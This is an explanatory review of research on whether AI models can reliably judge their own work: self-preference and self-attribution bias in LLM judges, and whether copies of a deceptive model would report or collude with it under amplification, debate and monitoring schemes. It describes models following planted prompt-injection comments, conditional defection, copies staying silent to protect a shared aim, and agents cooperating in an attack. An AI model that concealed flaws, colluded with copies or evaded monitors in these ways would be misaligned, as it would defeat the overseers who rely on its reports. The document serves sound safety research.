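- *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs of others. Something in the text itself may cause it, such as familiar wording, so it can occur when nobody has told the overseer who the author is.
- *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to judge an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as its own.

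Suppose an expert would rate M's login rewrite 3 out of 10 because its tokens expire at the wrong time. The engineer collects three ratings from sessions of M.

| What the session rates | Rating |
|---|---|
| Another company's rewrite, equally bad and with the same flaw, in a new session | 6 |
| M's rewrite in a new session, with no author given | 7 |
| M's rewrite in the session that wrote it | 9 |

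The blind spot accounts for the 3-point gap between the expert's rating and the rating of 6. Self-preference adds 1 point and self-attribution bias adds 2. Self-attribution bias is the easiest to isolate, because the engineer can keep the text the same and change only who appears to have written it. She needs two texts of equal quality to measure self-preference, and early experiments had no good way to establish that two texts were equally good.

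### Recognising and favouring one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asked either which was better or which it had written. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because order strongly affected the answers. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed.

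GPT-4 recognized its own summaries 73.5% of the time. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, its average preference for its own summaries was 0.91, where 0.5 would be neutral. Human readers also liked GPT-4's summaries best, but chose them in only 57% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 and 63% with Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained the models to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM from 0.54 to 0.90 and its score for preferring its own summaries from 0.58 to 0.90. Across many training runs, the two scores were linearly correlated, which the researchers took as initial evidence that recognition causes preference.

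Training on unrelated tasks also moved the models along that line, so the line may have another explanation. After learning to choose the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference, perhaps because it kept choosing the longer summary whatever the question was. A model trained to pick out its own summaries may likewise have kept picking them when asked which summary was better.

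The same work included an early version of the label test. GPT-4's preference score for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. But on CNN/DailyMail the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's scores hardly changed on either dataset.

Another possible explanation of self-preference is that a model favours text that is familiar to it, whether or not it recognises the text as its own. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it tends to be lowest for the model's own text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research that connects self-preference to perplexity, and research in which judges also favoured models from their own family. Familiarity could explain both findings, since related models probably write alike. If so, an earlier checkpoint or a fine-tuned copy of M would prefer M's work about as much as M does.

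### Allowing for hard questions

A model may also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. It has, after all, already failed the question once. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this, which they call the *evaluator quality baseline*:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model.
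2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference.
4. Measure the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the reference.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If s(a, r) is the probability that the judge prefers answer a to the reference r, the remaining self-preference is

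Δs = s(own answer, r) − s(other model's answer, r).

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20.0 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. This is a real preference, though it was measured on only 20 problems. Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time, 4.7 points less often than for other models' wrong answers.

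Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. In the summarisation task from 2024, the effect reversed. GPT-4 chose its own inferior CNN/DailyMail summaries 49.2% of the time, about 18 percentage points less often than it chose other models' inferior summaries. That result depends on the quality labels GPT-5 supplied, which determined which summaries counted as inferior.

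The matched answers might not be equally bad, because two answers can lose to the reference by different margins. The researchers checked this by keeping only cases in which both models had given the same wrong answer, and the results were consistent but noisier. Some self-preference remained, and larger models showed more of it. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 23.3 points, compared with 0.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

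The re-analysis is good evidence that earlier work overstated self-preference. It is less reassuring about oversight, because a judge that accepts wrong answers from every model will accept M's wrong answers too. The baseline also subtracts the effect of blind spots the judge shares with other models, since those models may give the same wrong answer the judge would. Hiding the author's name does not remove these blind spots.

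### Changing only the label

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated authorship from wording by having models select story elements instead of writing text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

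When the judges saw no labels, seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than others'. This mostly reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's among the best. After the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, although a further analysis that let the effect vary by judge found no significant preference.

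In a second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge itself and one by another model. They showed the judge one selection at a time and described it, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model.

| Who made the selection | Average score when labelled the judge's own | Average score when labelled another model's |
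|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label naming the author moved the score by 0.43 points, while the true author made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

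Neither task has right answers, so it is uncertain whether a label would change a judge's verdict on whether code works. The blind result is also weak evidence on whether judges prefer their own wording, because they saw none of it.

### The same action in three places

A conversation with a chat model consists of turns, which belong either to the user or to the assistant, the model's own role. A developer can therefore attribute an action to the model without saying so, by leaving the action in the assistant's turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with actions in three places:

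- **User's turn:** the action appears in a new conversation, as material that the user wants the model to assess.
- **Same assistant turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous assistant turn:** the model produces the action in one reply, and the user then asks it for a rating.

In one set of experiments, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when the patch was in the user's turn, 0.92 when it was in a previous assistant turn, and 0.89 when it was in the same turn as the rating. The models therefore put about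 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the first case, 8 in the second, and 11 in the third. Most of the change came from higher ratings for failing patches, which are the ones an overseer has to catch.

In a security test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They then asked the model whether to approve the patches in which it had followed these instructions. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

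The tool-use tests included a simulated company whose AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 when the action appeared in a user's turn, but 0 when the action was its own. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but the opposite reversals were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, reported that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

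The same model gave the same action a worse rating when it appeared in a user's turn, so it had the knowledge needed to criticise the action. A shared blind spot therefore can't explain these results. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the security of its code also did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. With the patch in the user's turn, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The effect of labels on story selections was similar in size, although the two results seem to conflict. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5%. Stated authorship probably has a small effect that is easier to detect on matters of taste, while the larger effect comes from putting the action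 in the assistant's turn.

### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action it was rating. Khullar and colleagues also inserted one model's patches into another model's assistant turn, as if the second model had written them. For most pairs of models, the second model rated these patches about as strictly as when they appeared in a user's turn. Models were not noticeably more lenient toward their own patches in a user's turn, either. Large leniency toward code occurred only when the model had written the code and the code appeared in its own turn.

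This matters because developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of actions, usually produced by people or other models. On such a collection, AUROC for code correctness was 0.99 in all three formats. A developer would conclude that a follow-up question in the same conversation works as well as a new session. It also takes less computation, because the software can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. Suppose she blocks any patch rated below 7, because nearly every failing patch in the collection scores 5 or 6. If M rates its own failing patches two points higher, most of them will score 7 or 8 and get through. She would discover this only by testing M on patches it had just written.

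The rule has exceptions. In 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, about half of them involving phishing or scam emails, ratings shifted noticeably even though the rating models had not chosen the actions. The experiments were short, with a single action and a simple prompt, so they don't show how large the bias becomes after M has worked for hours. They also don't explain why a model rates a patch more gently when it produced the patch itself.

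### Errors that models leave in their own answers

Khullar and colleagues studied ratings, but a similar asymmetry appears when models can correct an error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In a simple example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but ended its answer without correcting it when the 3 was in its own answer.

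Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average is 64.5% across 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering. This blind spot differs from the one a model shares with its copy because the model can correct these errors when they appear elsewhere.

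Training data seems to be much of the cause. In several standard datasets for training chat models, at least half of the examples contained no expressions such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contained corrections, reduced it by 76.0%. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of activations that distinguished an error in the assistant's turn from the same error in the user's turn. Subtracting this pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own answers. But *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that no earlier method for improving self-correction came with a formal explanation of why a model is less able to detect an error in text it has written.

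Tsui found that reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias persisted with reasoning. Differences between the tests could explain this. Tsui had the model continue an answer containing an error it had not made, so a habit of rechecking could lead it to correct the error. Khullar and colleagues asked the model to judge a finished action that was really its own.

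### Refining and reviewing in one session

In self-refinement, a model usually critiques its output in the same context where it wrote it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied six models on translation, mathematics and constrained writing. Refinement made the outputs more fluent and easier to understand, but also increased the models' tendency to favour their own work. Using larger models or giving them accurate external feedback reduced this bias.

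Direct evidence for using a new session instead is mixed in ordinary reviewing. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors in the same 30 code samples, tutorials and scripts that he later used to compare reviewers from different companies.

| How Claude reviewed the work | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
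| A second time, in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| In a new session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| In a new session, with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

On a score that combines both columns, a review in a new session with only the finished work did reliably better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review there. In the first version of the paper, Song had claimed an advantage over the single review, but he withdrew the claim after excluding a run whose records he could not verify. The errors were also planted, which makes this a weak test of self-attribution bias, because that bias is strongest for mistakes the model made itself.

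A model can also be too strict when it reviews its own work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review detected more errors than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct and did not significantly improve accuracy. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. The damage was limited because the answering model changed only 3 of the 18 correct answers that self-review rejected, although all 3 became wrong.

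### What a fresh copy changes

Much of the leniency in these experiments comes from the conversation rather than the weights. The engineer would therefore do better to have a fresh copy review the login change, presented as coming from a user, than to ask the instance that wrote it, even though both have the same weights. The reviewing tool Kleene already works this way. Confession training questions the instance that acted, so it may be subject to the bias.

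She can do this and keep M's context. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving both the action and the transcript into a new conversation. The copy can then learn that half the tests never ran, but it sees M's earlier work as material to assess rather than as its own reply. It might still recognise M's style, as GPT-4 recognised its own summaries, but the ratings of code in the user's turn suggest that style alone made little difference.

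Starting a new session doesn't correct a false belief in the model's weights, such as the wrong expiry time for login tokens. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as someone else's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

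## Whether a copy would report a misaligned original

A copy that misses an honest mistake, or understates its severity, still reports what it finds. But M might have left the hole in the login check on purpose, because access to customer accounts would help it pursue a goal. A *deceptive model* behaves well under oversight in order to pass, not because it has the goal its developer intended. If M is deceptive, the instance that the engineer questions in a second session is deceptive too.

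The objection to using a copy runs as follows:

1. M has an aim that its developer did not intend.
2. That aim lies in M's weights.
3. A copy has the same weights, so it has the same aim.
4. The aim gives the copy a reason to protect what M did.
5. The aim is at work when the copy reviews the change.
6. Therefore the copy conceals the flaw.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) separates two problems that arise when a model M oversees itself. The *oversight problem* is how an overseer with good aims could find and correct bad behaviour in M. The *recursion problem* is how to keep an overseer built from a badly behaved M from behaving badly too. A copy that shares M's bad aim runs into the recursion problem however much it knows about the code.

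### Aims from the weights and aims from the context

A model carries only its weights from training into a session, so any aim that training produced must be in those weights. But an aim can also come from the session. Suppose M opened a file containing an attacker's instructions to weaken the login check, and followed them. Its weights may be no worse than before, and a fresh copy that never sees the file has no reason to hide the flaw.

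The engineer may want to give the copy M's full transcript so that it knows what M knew, but the copy would then also read the attacker's instructions. In this case, a copy that sees only the finished code is safer but less well informed.

### Aims for one session and aims for the world

Identical weights give the copy the same kind of aim as M, but the two aims may still require different outcomes, as when two runners both want to win the same race. Whether they do depends on whether M's aim refers to its own session or to a state of the world that every instance would pursue.

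| What M aims for | Does a copy gain by concealing M's flaw? |
|---|---|
| A high score in its own session | No, if the copy's own score depends on finding flaws |
| High scores for all sessions of the model | Partly, since a report lowers M's score and raises the copy's |
| Keeping its weights as they are | Yes, since the developer would retrain the weights they share |
| A way into the company's systems | Yes |

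If M wants to keep its weights unchanged, so does its copy, and by reporting M the copy would also reveal its own misalignment and face the same retraining. A rival company's model would lose nothing by reporting M.

OpenAI's coding agents provide some evidence about which kind of aim is common. One of the company's researchers said in 2026 that the main misbehaviour they see is an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to complete it, and that the goals involved seem confined to the task. A copy with that obsession would try hard to find flaws if that were its task. It might also fake thoroughness, which would be a problem for the engineer, but the copy wouldn't be doing it to protect M.

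Hubinger calls a model *myopic* if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, rather than by the output's consequences. A myopic copy has no reason to conceal M's flaw, because concealment is useful only for its later effects. Hubinger suggests that an overseer could check for myopia instead of looking for deception directly, since myopia rules deception out and may be easier to verify.

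However, rewarding a model for the outcome of a long task works against myopia, because it favours planning ahead. Scoring each answer separately does not have this problem. Companies want models that can spend six hours on a login change, and a model that can do this may also care about consequences.

### Whether a new question calls up the same aim

The same weights behave differently in different contexts. If M pursues its aim only during long stretches of independent work, a copy that gets a short question about forty files may answer honestly. The copy would then help the engineer even though it shares M's misaligned weights.

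She can't easily tell this harmless case from a worse one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes *conditional defection*, in which a deceptive model behaves acceptably until it has reason to think it is no longer in training. Its good and bad behaviour come from the same aim. A copy that reports every flaw she plants as a test might still not report M's real flaw.

A simple calculation shows how much a good record is worth if the copy does not distinguish tests from real use. Suppose the copy has some fixed chance of behaving badly in each review, and the engineer begins with no idea what that chance is, so that she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n good reviews, the probability of at least one bad review among the next m is

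m / (n + m + 1).

After 10,000 good reviews, the probability of at least one bad review is about 1% in the next 100 and about 50% in the next 10,000. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* acknowledges that the starting assumption is pessimistic. The calculation also assumes that real reviews resemble the tests in every way that affects the copy's behaviour. A deceptive model looks for differences between tests and real reviews, so its test record is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in real reviews.

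### The inductive argument

The main reply to the objection is to use an amplified earlier version of M, one the developer has reason to trust, instead of an exact copy. In a version Christiano proposed in 2017, iterated amplification starts from a person with good aims. Google DeepMind's safety plan includes a similar idea called bootstrapping, in which the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judges the next.

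Christiano also explained that the overseer should not simply consult the current M, because M could then influence the reward that trains it, and the distorted reward would favour more of the same influence. To avoid this, the person must sometimes work without M or consult an older version.

Write Mₙ for the nth version of the model. The argument has five premises:

1. M₀ has good aims.
2. If Mₙ has good aims, so does Amp(Mₙ).
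3. Amp(Mₙ) is at least as strong as Mₙ₊₁.
4. The model changes slowly enough that Mₙ₊₁ cannot become deceptive and learn to fool Amp(Mₙ) before the next check.
5. If Mₙ₊₁ has bad aims, an honest check by Amp(Mₙ) finds them, and the developer can correct them.

If all of these hold, M₁ has good aims because Amp(M₀) checked it, M₂ has good aims because Amp(M₁) checked it, and so on for every later version. The engineer never has to rely on a deceptive overseer, because any deceptive version is caught before it can become one. The premises need to hold only for models that training could pass through.

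*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes how the check could work. Suppose M needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from its earlier self. At step 6,000, the developer uses the amplified version from step 5,000 to inspect M. If the overseer finds bad behaviour, it inspects the version halfway between those two steps and keeps halving the interval, which locates the step where the behaviour began in about ten inspections. The developer then retrains from just before that step. The scheme can still work if M develops bad aims in fewer than 1,000 steps, because that figure is how long M takes to become able to fool the overseer.

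### Finding a first version to trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that the chain can start safely. He argues that if M₀ gets its good aims by imitating good people, the imitation must be extremely close, and a system capable of that would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Because M₀ is the first model in the chain, no earlier model could have checked it.

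Christiano agrees that no one can count on perfect imitation. He hopes instead for early versions that are much less competent than people and make many mistakes, but don't work toward a bad aim. Hubinger adds that people would have to do most of the checking at this stage, with tools good enough to let them understand simple models without help.

Another critic warned against mistaking systems that are not yet dangerous for aligned ones. A weak M₀ may pass every test because it can't do harm. Its results would then be little evidence of how a stronger version with the same aims would behave.

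A similar dispute arose over DeepMind's plan. A commenter argued that no fully aligned model exists and that bootstrapping could make each model at most as well aligned as the one before. One of its authors replied that alignment could improve along the way, because a more capable model is better at finding inputs on which its successor would misbehave, and the developer can train on those. This is a good answer if the predecessor's faults are gaps in its training, but a deceptive predecessor may not report the inputs it finds, however skilled it is at finding them.

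### Whether amplification preserves good aims

Yudkowsky also objects that a system can have bad aims even if every part of it has good ones. He compares amplification to John Searle's *Chinese Room*, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce replies in Chinese. If one of those replies is an order for a meal, the person's own taste in food has no influence on it. Similarly, if a thousand instances of M each answer a small question about the login code and none of them understands the whole, their good intentions may not affect the verdict.

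Christiano accepts that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argues that bad aims come specifically from a powerful search for whatever scores well by some measure, and that people can combine the parts without setting up such a search. Yudkowsky doubts that a crowd of modest reasoners could solve very hard problems without one. They therefore disagree about whether people can divide hard problems into parts that someone understands, and Christiano hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle the question.

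*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a further difficulty, *suboptimality alignment*, in which a model may behave well only because it has not thought long enough to see that deception would serve its aims. Amplification gives M more time and help, so the change from M to Amp(M) could itself lead to deception. The person in Amp(M) offers some protection because she reads the answers and writes the verdict herself, but she depends on M for whatever she cannot check.

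### Strength and hiding

Premise 3 fails if M becomes more capable than its overseer, and Hubinger's schemes do not rule this out. Even a more capable overseer could fail, because hiding deceptive reasoning may be easier than finding it, according to Hubinger. He adds that which side has the advantage depends heavily on the overseer's transparency tools. Once M is deceptive, it may also start to obscure its reasoning, so the checks must be frequent enough to catch deception as it first appears.

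But the overseer can reject a deceptive M without finding the deception. It can start out uncertain about M and stay uncertain unless M's workings are clear enough to reveal any bad aim. If M hides something, it then fails the check for being opaque, just as the engineer could refuse any login change that she and her copies cannot follow.

This reply instead requires that a capable model exist that is transparent enough to convince an honest overseer, and that training be able to find it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this the most critical condition. If no such model exists, nothing useful can pass the developer's check. Christiano saw the same drawback in rejecting every action the overseer doesn't understand.

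Developers could make M more likely to pass by training it on the overseer's verdict, as relaxed adversarial training does. This can push M away from deception from the start, whereas occasional checks may come after M has already become deceptive. But M may learn only to pass, so a good verdict is weaker evidence if M was trained against that overseer.

Hubinger thinks approval-based amplification could make this worse, because M gains by misleading the person and may become more inclined to hide facts during oversight. But he also thinks M may learn to give people helpful information, which could make Amp(M) a better overseer.

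### Flaws that the training process exploits

The inductive argument concerns bad aims in M, but Wei Dai pointed out to Hubinger that an overseer could also fail when M has none. Suppose the overseer has a blind spot, and one way of thinking about logins happens to produce code that falls within it. Training rewards that code and so strengthens that way of thinking, which puts pressure on the blind spot even though M isn't trying to fool anyone. An overseer that reads M's thoughts for signs of an attack would find only thoughts about logins.

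Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and gave several reasons for hope:

- The overseer can inspect the sequence of earlier versions and see how each part of M came about.
- An overseer that knows everything M knows is not open to tricks that rely on M's private knowledge.
- If the overseer is merely unsure about M, the developer can retrain M to be more transparent.
- Training changes a model slowly and continuously, so some earlier version, once amplified, should be able to oversee the current one.

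Dai objected that ruling out one class of failures is not enough, and that a convincing argument would have to list every class and show that the overseer catches each. He said that even an unintelligent training process could find the overseer's flaws if it had enough computing power. He also doubted that training would stay slow, because people sometimes improve things in leaps, so an algorithm could too, and amplification is supposed to benefit from better training algorithms as researchers invent them. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods were not gradual. When Dai asked what looking for attacks would involve and how anyone could be sure of catching them all, Hubinger called it the hard part and still a very open question.

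Hubinger and Dai agreed more once they noticed that they were discussing different schemes. In Hubinger's, M learns its answers by imitation, so training puts pressure on the overseer only through the transparency check. In Dai's, M is also rewarded for its answers, so training can exploit any weakness in how the overseer scores them. Dai was much more optimistic about the imitation-only scheme, and Hubinger said he was more sceptical than Christiano about departing from it. Developers now train coding models largely by reward, so Dai's version is more relevant to the engineer.

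### How errors accumulate

Even if every premise usually holds, the argument depends on a long series of steps. Suppose each new version has a 99% chance of keeping good aims, independently of the others. The chance that all of the first 50 do so is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

To reach 95% after 50 versions, the developer would need each step to be about 99.9% reliable.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the steps share a cause of failure, such as a transparency tool that either works for all 50 versions or for none, the chance of 50 successes could be close to 99%. The outlook is worse if each step is harder than the last. Christiano warned that the probability of error might grow exponentially as the process continues. For example, if the probability of error is 0.1% at the first step and doubles each time, it reaches 51% at the tenth, and the chance that all ten succeed is about 28%.

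A failed step also does more damage here than in most chains of reasoning. If M₂₀ is deceptive, it becomes part of the overseer for M₂₁, and the developer can no longer rely on later checks to find the mistake. Keeping old versions and letting them occasionally inspect new ones would help, as long as the old versions can still understand the new ones.

### Rewarding copies for exposing each other

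Debate addresses the objection differently, by giving opposing rewards to two debaters with the same weights. If M defends the login change and its copy earns a reward for finding the hole, the copy has a reason to report it.

This works if the debaters want to win more than anything else. A reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but a deceptive model pursues its own aim and seeks rewards only as a means to it. Suppose each instance values a win at 10 and the survival of M's hole in the login check at 100. The game makes them opponents, but both want the hole to survive, so the copy gains more by staying quiet than by reporting the hole and winning.

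Adding reviewers might restore the incentive to report. Suppose the hole survives only if all k other reviewers also stay quiet, and each independently does so with probability 0.5. Then silence is worth 100 × 0.5ᵏ to the copy. With three other reviewers this is 12.5, more than the 10 for a win, but with four it is 6.25, so the copy does better by reporting. But exact copies with the same information don't decide independently. Each can expect the others to reason as it does, so silence may stay worth nearly 100 however many copies the engineer adds.

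Hubinger points to two difficulties with training debaters to catch deception. The debaters need examples of deception to learn from, and producing these seems to require building deceptive models, which the developer wants to avoid. Debate also requires some deception, because the second debater may have to argue for an answer it does not believe. A rule against dangerous deception would have to allow this.

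### Whether capable systems would cooperate anyway

Yudkowsky thinks that opposed rewards would not stop very capable systems from cooperating with each other, even if they had different weights and aims. If 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it hubris to expect people to make them choose betrayal. The systems could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People could not join such an agreement, because they cannot predict the systems well enough.

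His argument doesn't require the systems to want similar things, because they usually have something to gain from a deal unless their goals are exact opposites. A commenter disagreed, arguing that two systems with far-reaching plans for the world are rivals in the long run, so any alliance between them is temporary. Another replied that both might still prefer to remove human control first and then toss a coin for the result, since a half chance of getting everything is better than being switched off. Copies that want the same outcome could cooperate without the coin toss.

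Yudkowsky also sees a risk in the task itself, because AI systems built to detect one another's deceptions have to think about minds, conflict and deception. He would rather have a system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if the system starts thinking about minds at all.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues for the opposite conclusion. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, repeats them with comments from 2025. The last column of the table applies these conditions to oversight by copies of M.

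| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Copies of M as overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | As many as the developer pays for |
| Success even if some refuse to take part | Failure if even one refuses | One honest report can be enough, if a person can check it |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Same history; opposed rewards at most |
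| Free communication | Limited channels | The developer can limit them |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | The developer can start a new session for each review |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Little such knowledge | Same knowledge from training |

Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to create most of the conditions in the middle column anyway, because several different systems give better answers than one and a variety of critics catches more errors. His proposal therefore supports oversight by many different systems, and copies lack the diversity it depends on. Limits on communication may also do less to stop copies from coordinating, since two copies can reach the same decision without communicating.

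*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argues that if several models must agree before an action goes ahead, one good model is enough to block a bad action, but this helps only if the models' chances of being good are fairly independent. Suppose each separately trained model has a 20% chance of being deceptive. If those chances are independent, the probability that three such models are all deceptive is 0.8%, compared with 20% for three copies of one model.

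Yudkowsky presented his argument as the standard one, and Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach takes something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Drexler also rejects the idea that AI systems are minds with interests to pursue. A system can answer questions extremely well without wanting anything, and a copy of such a system has no shared aim to protect. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof. He allowed that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but he doubted whether they could do enough to prevent harm from stronger systems built soon afterwards.

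One commenter found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups but agreed with Yudkowsky about unrestricted two-player games such as debate, expecting collusion to become nearly certain as the players became more capable. This seems the most reasonable reading of Drexler's own list, and it applies more strongly when the two players have the same weights.

Instances of one model can act together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that hundreds of agents, mostly running on a single OpenAI model, cooperated in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were working on tasks, not assigned to review other copies, so the investigation doesn't show whether a reviewer would have joined in.

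### Monitors built from the same model

OpenAI reported in 2026 that it monitors 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents with its most powerful model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor reads everything an agent saw, wrote and did, including its written reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI said it had not yet detected any real case of sabotage, scheming, or a model deliberately performing below its ability.

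A commenter asked whether the latest model, if it monitors itself and really does begin to scheme, would decide not to report what it sees. One of the OpenAI researchers responsible for the monitoring agreed that this is a concern and that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it. The researcher still preferred the most powerful models as monitors for now, because the misbehaviour they mostly see is models trying too hard to finish the task. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, read each record.

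When a copy reports no scheming, that is weaker evidence that the original isn't scheming than the same report from an independent monitor, because a scheming copy would also report none. OpenAI's monitor did flag everything employees had noticed and reported on their own, along with other cases. This is good evidence that it catches misbehaviour visible to people, but little evidence that it catches misbehaviour only the model would recognise.

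Older models are a partial safeguard because they have different weights and may predate any misaligned aim the newest model has acquired. Another commenter cautioned that small models trained to imitate a large one might inherit its misalignment, so different weights alone would not make them independent. When asked how OpenAI tests its monitor against deliberate evasion, the researcher said that a model would first have to plan the evasion, and that current models' written reasoning would probably reveal the plan. The researcher called further testing of this kind a high priority.
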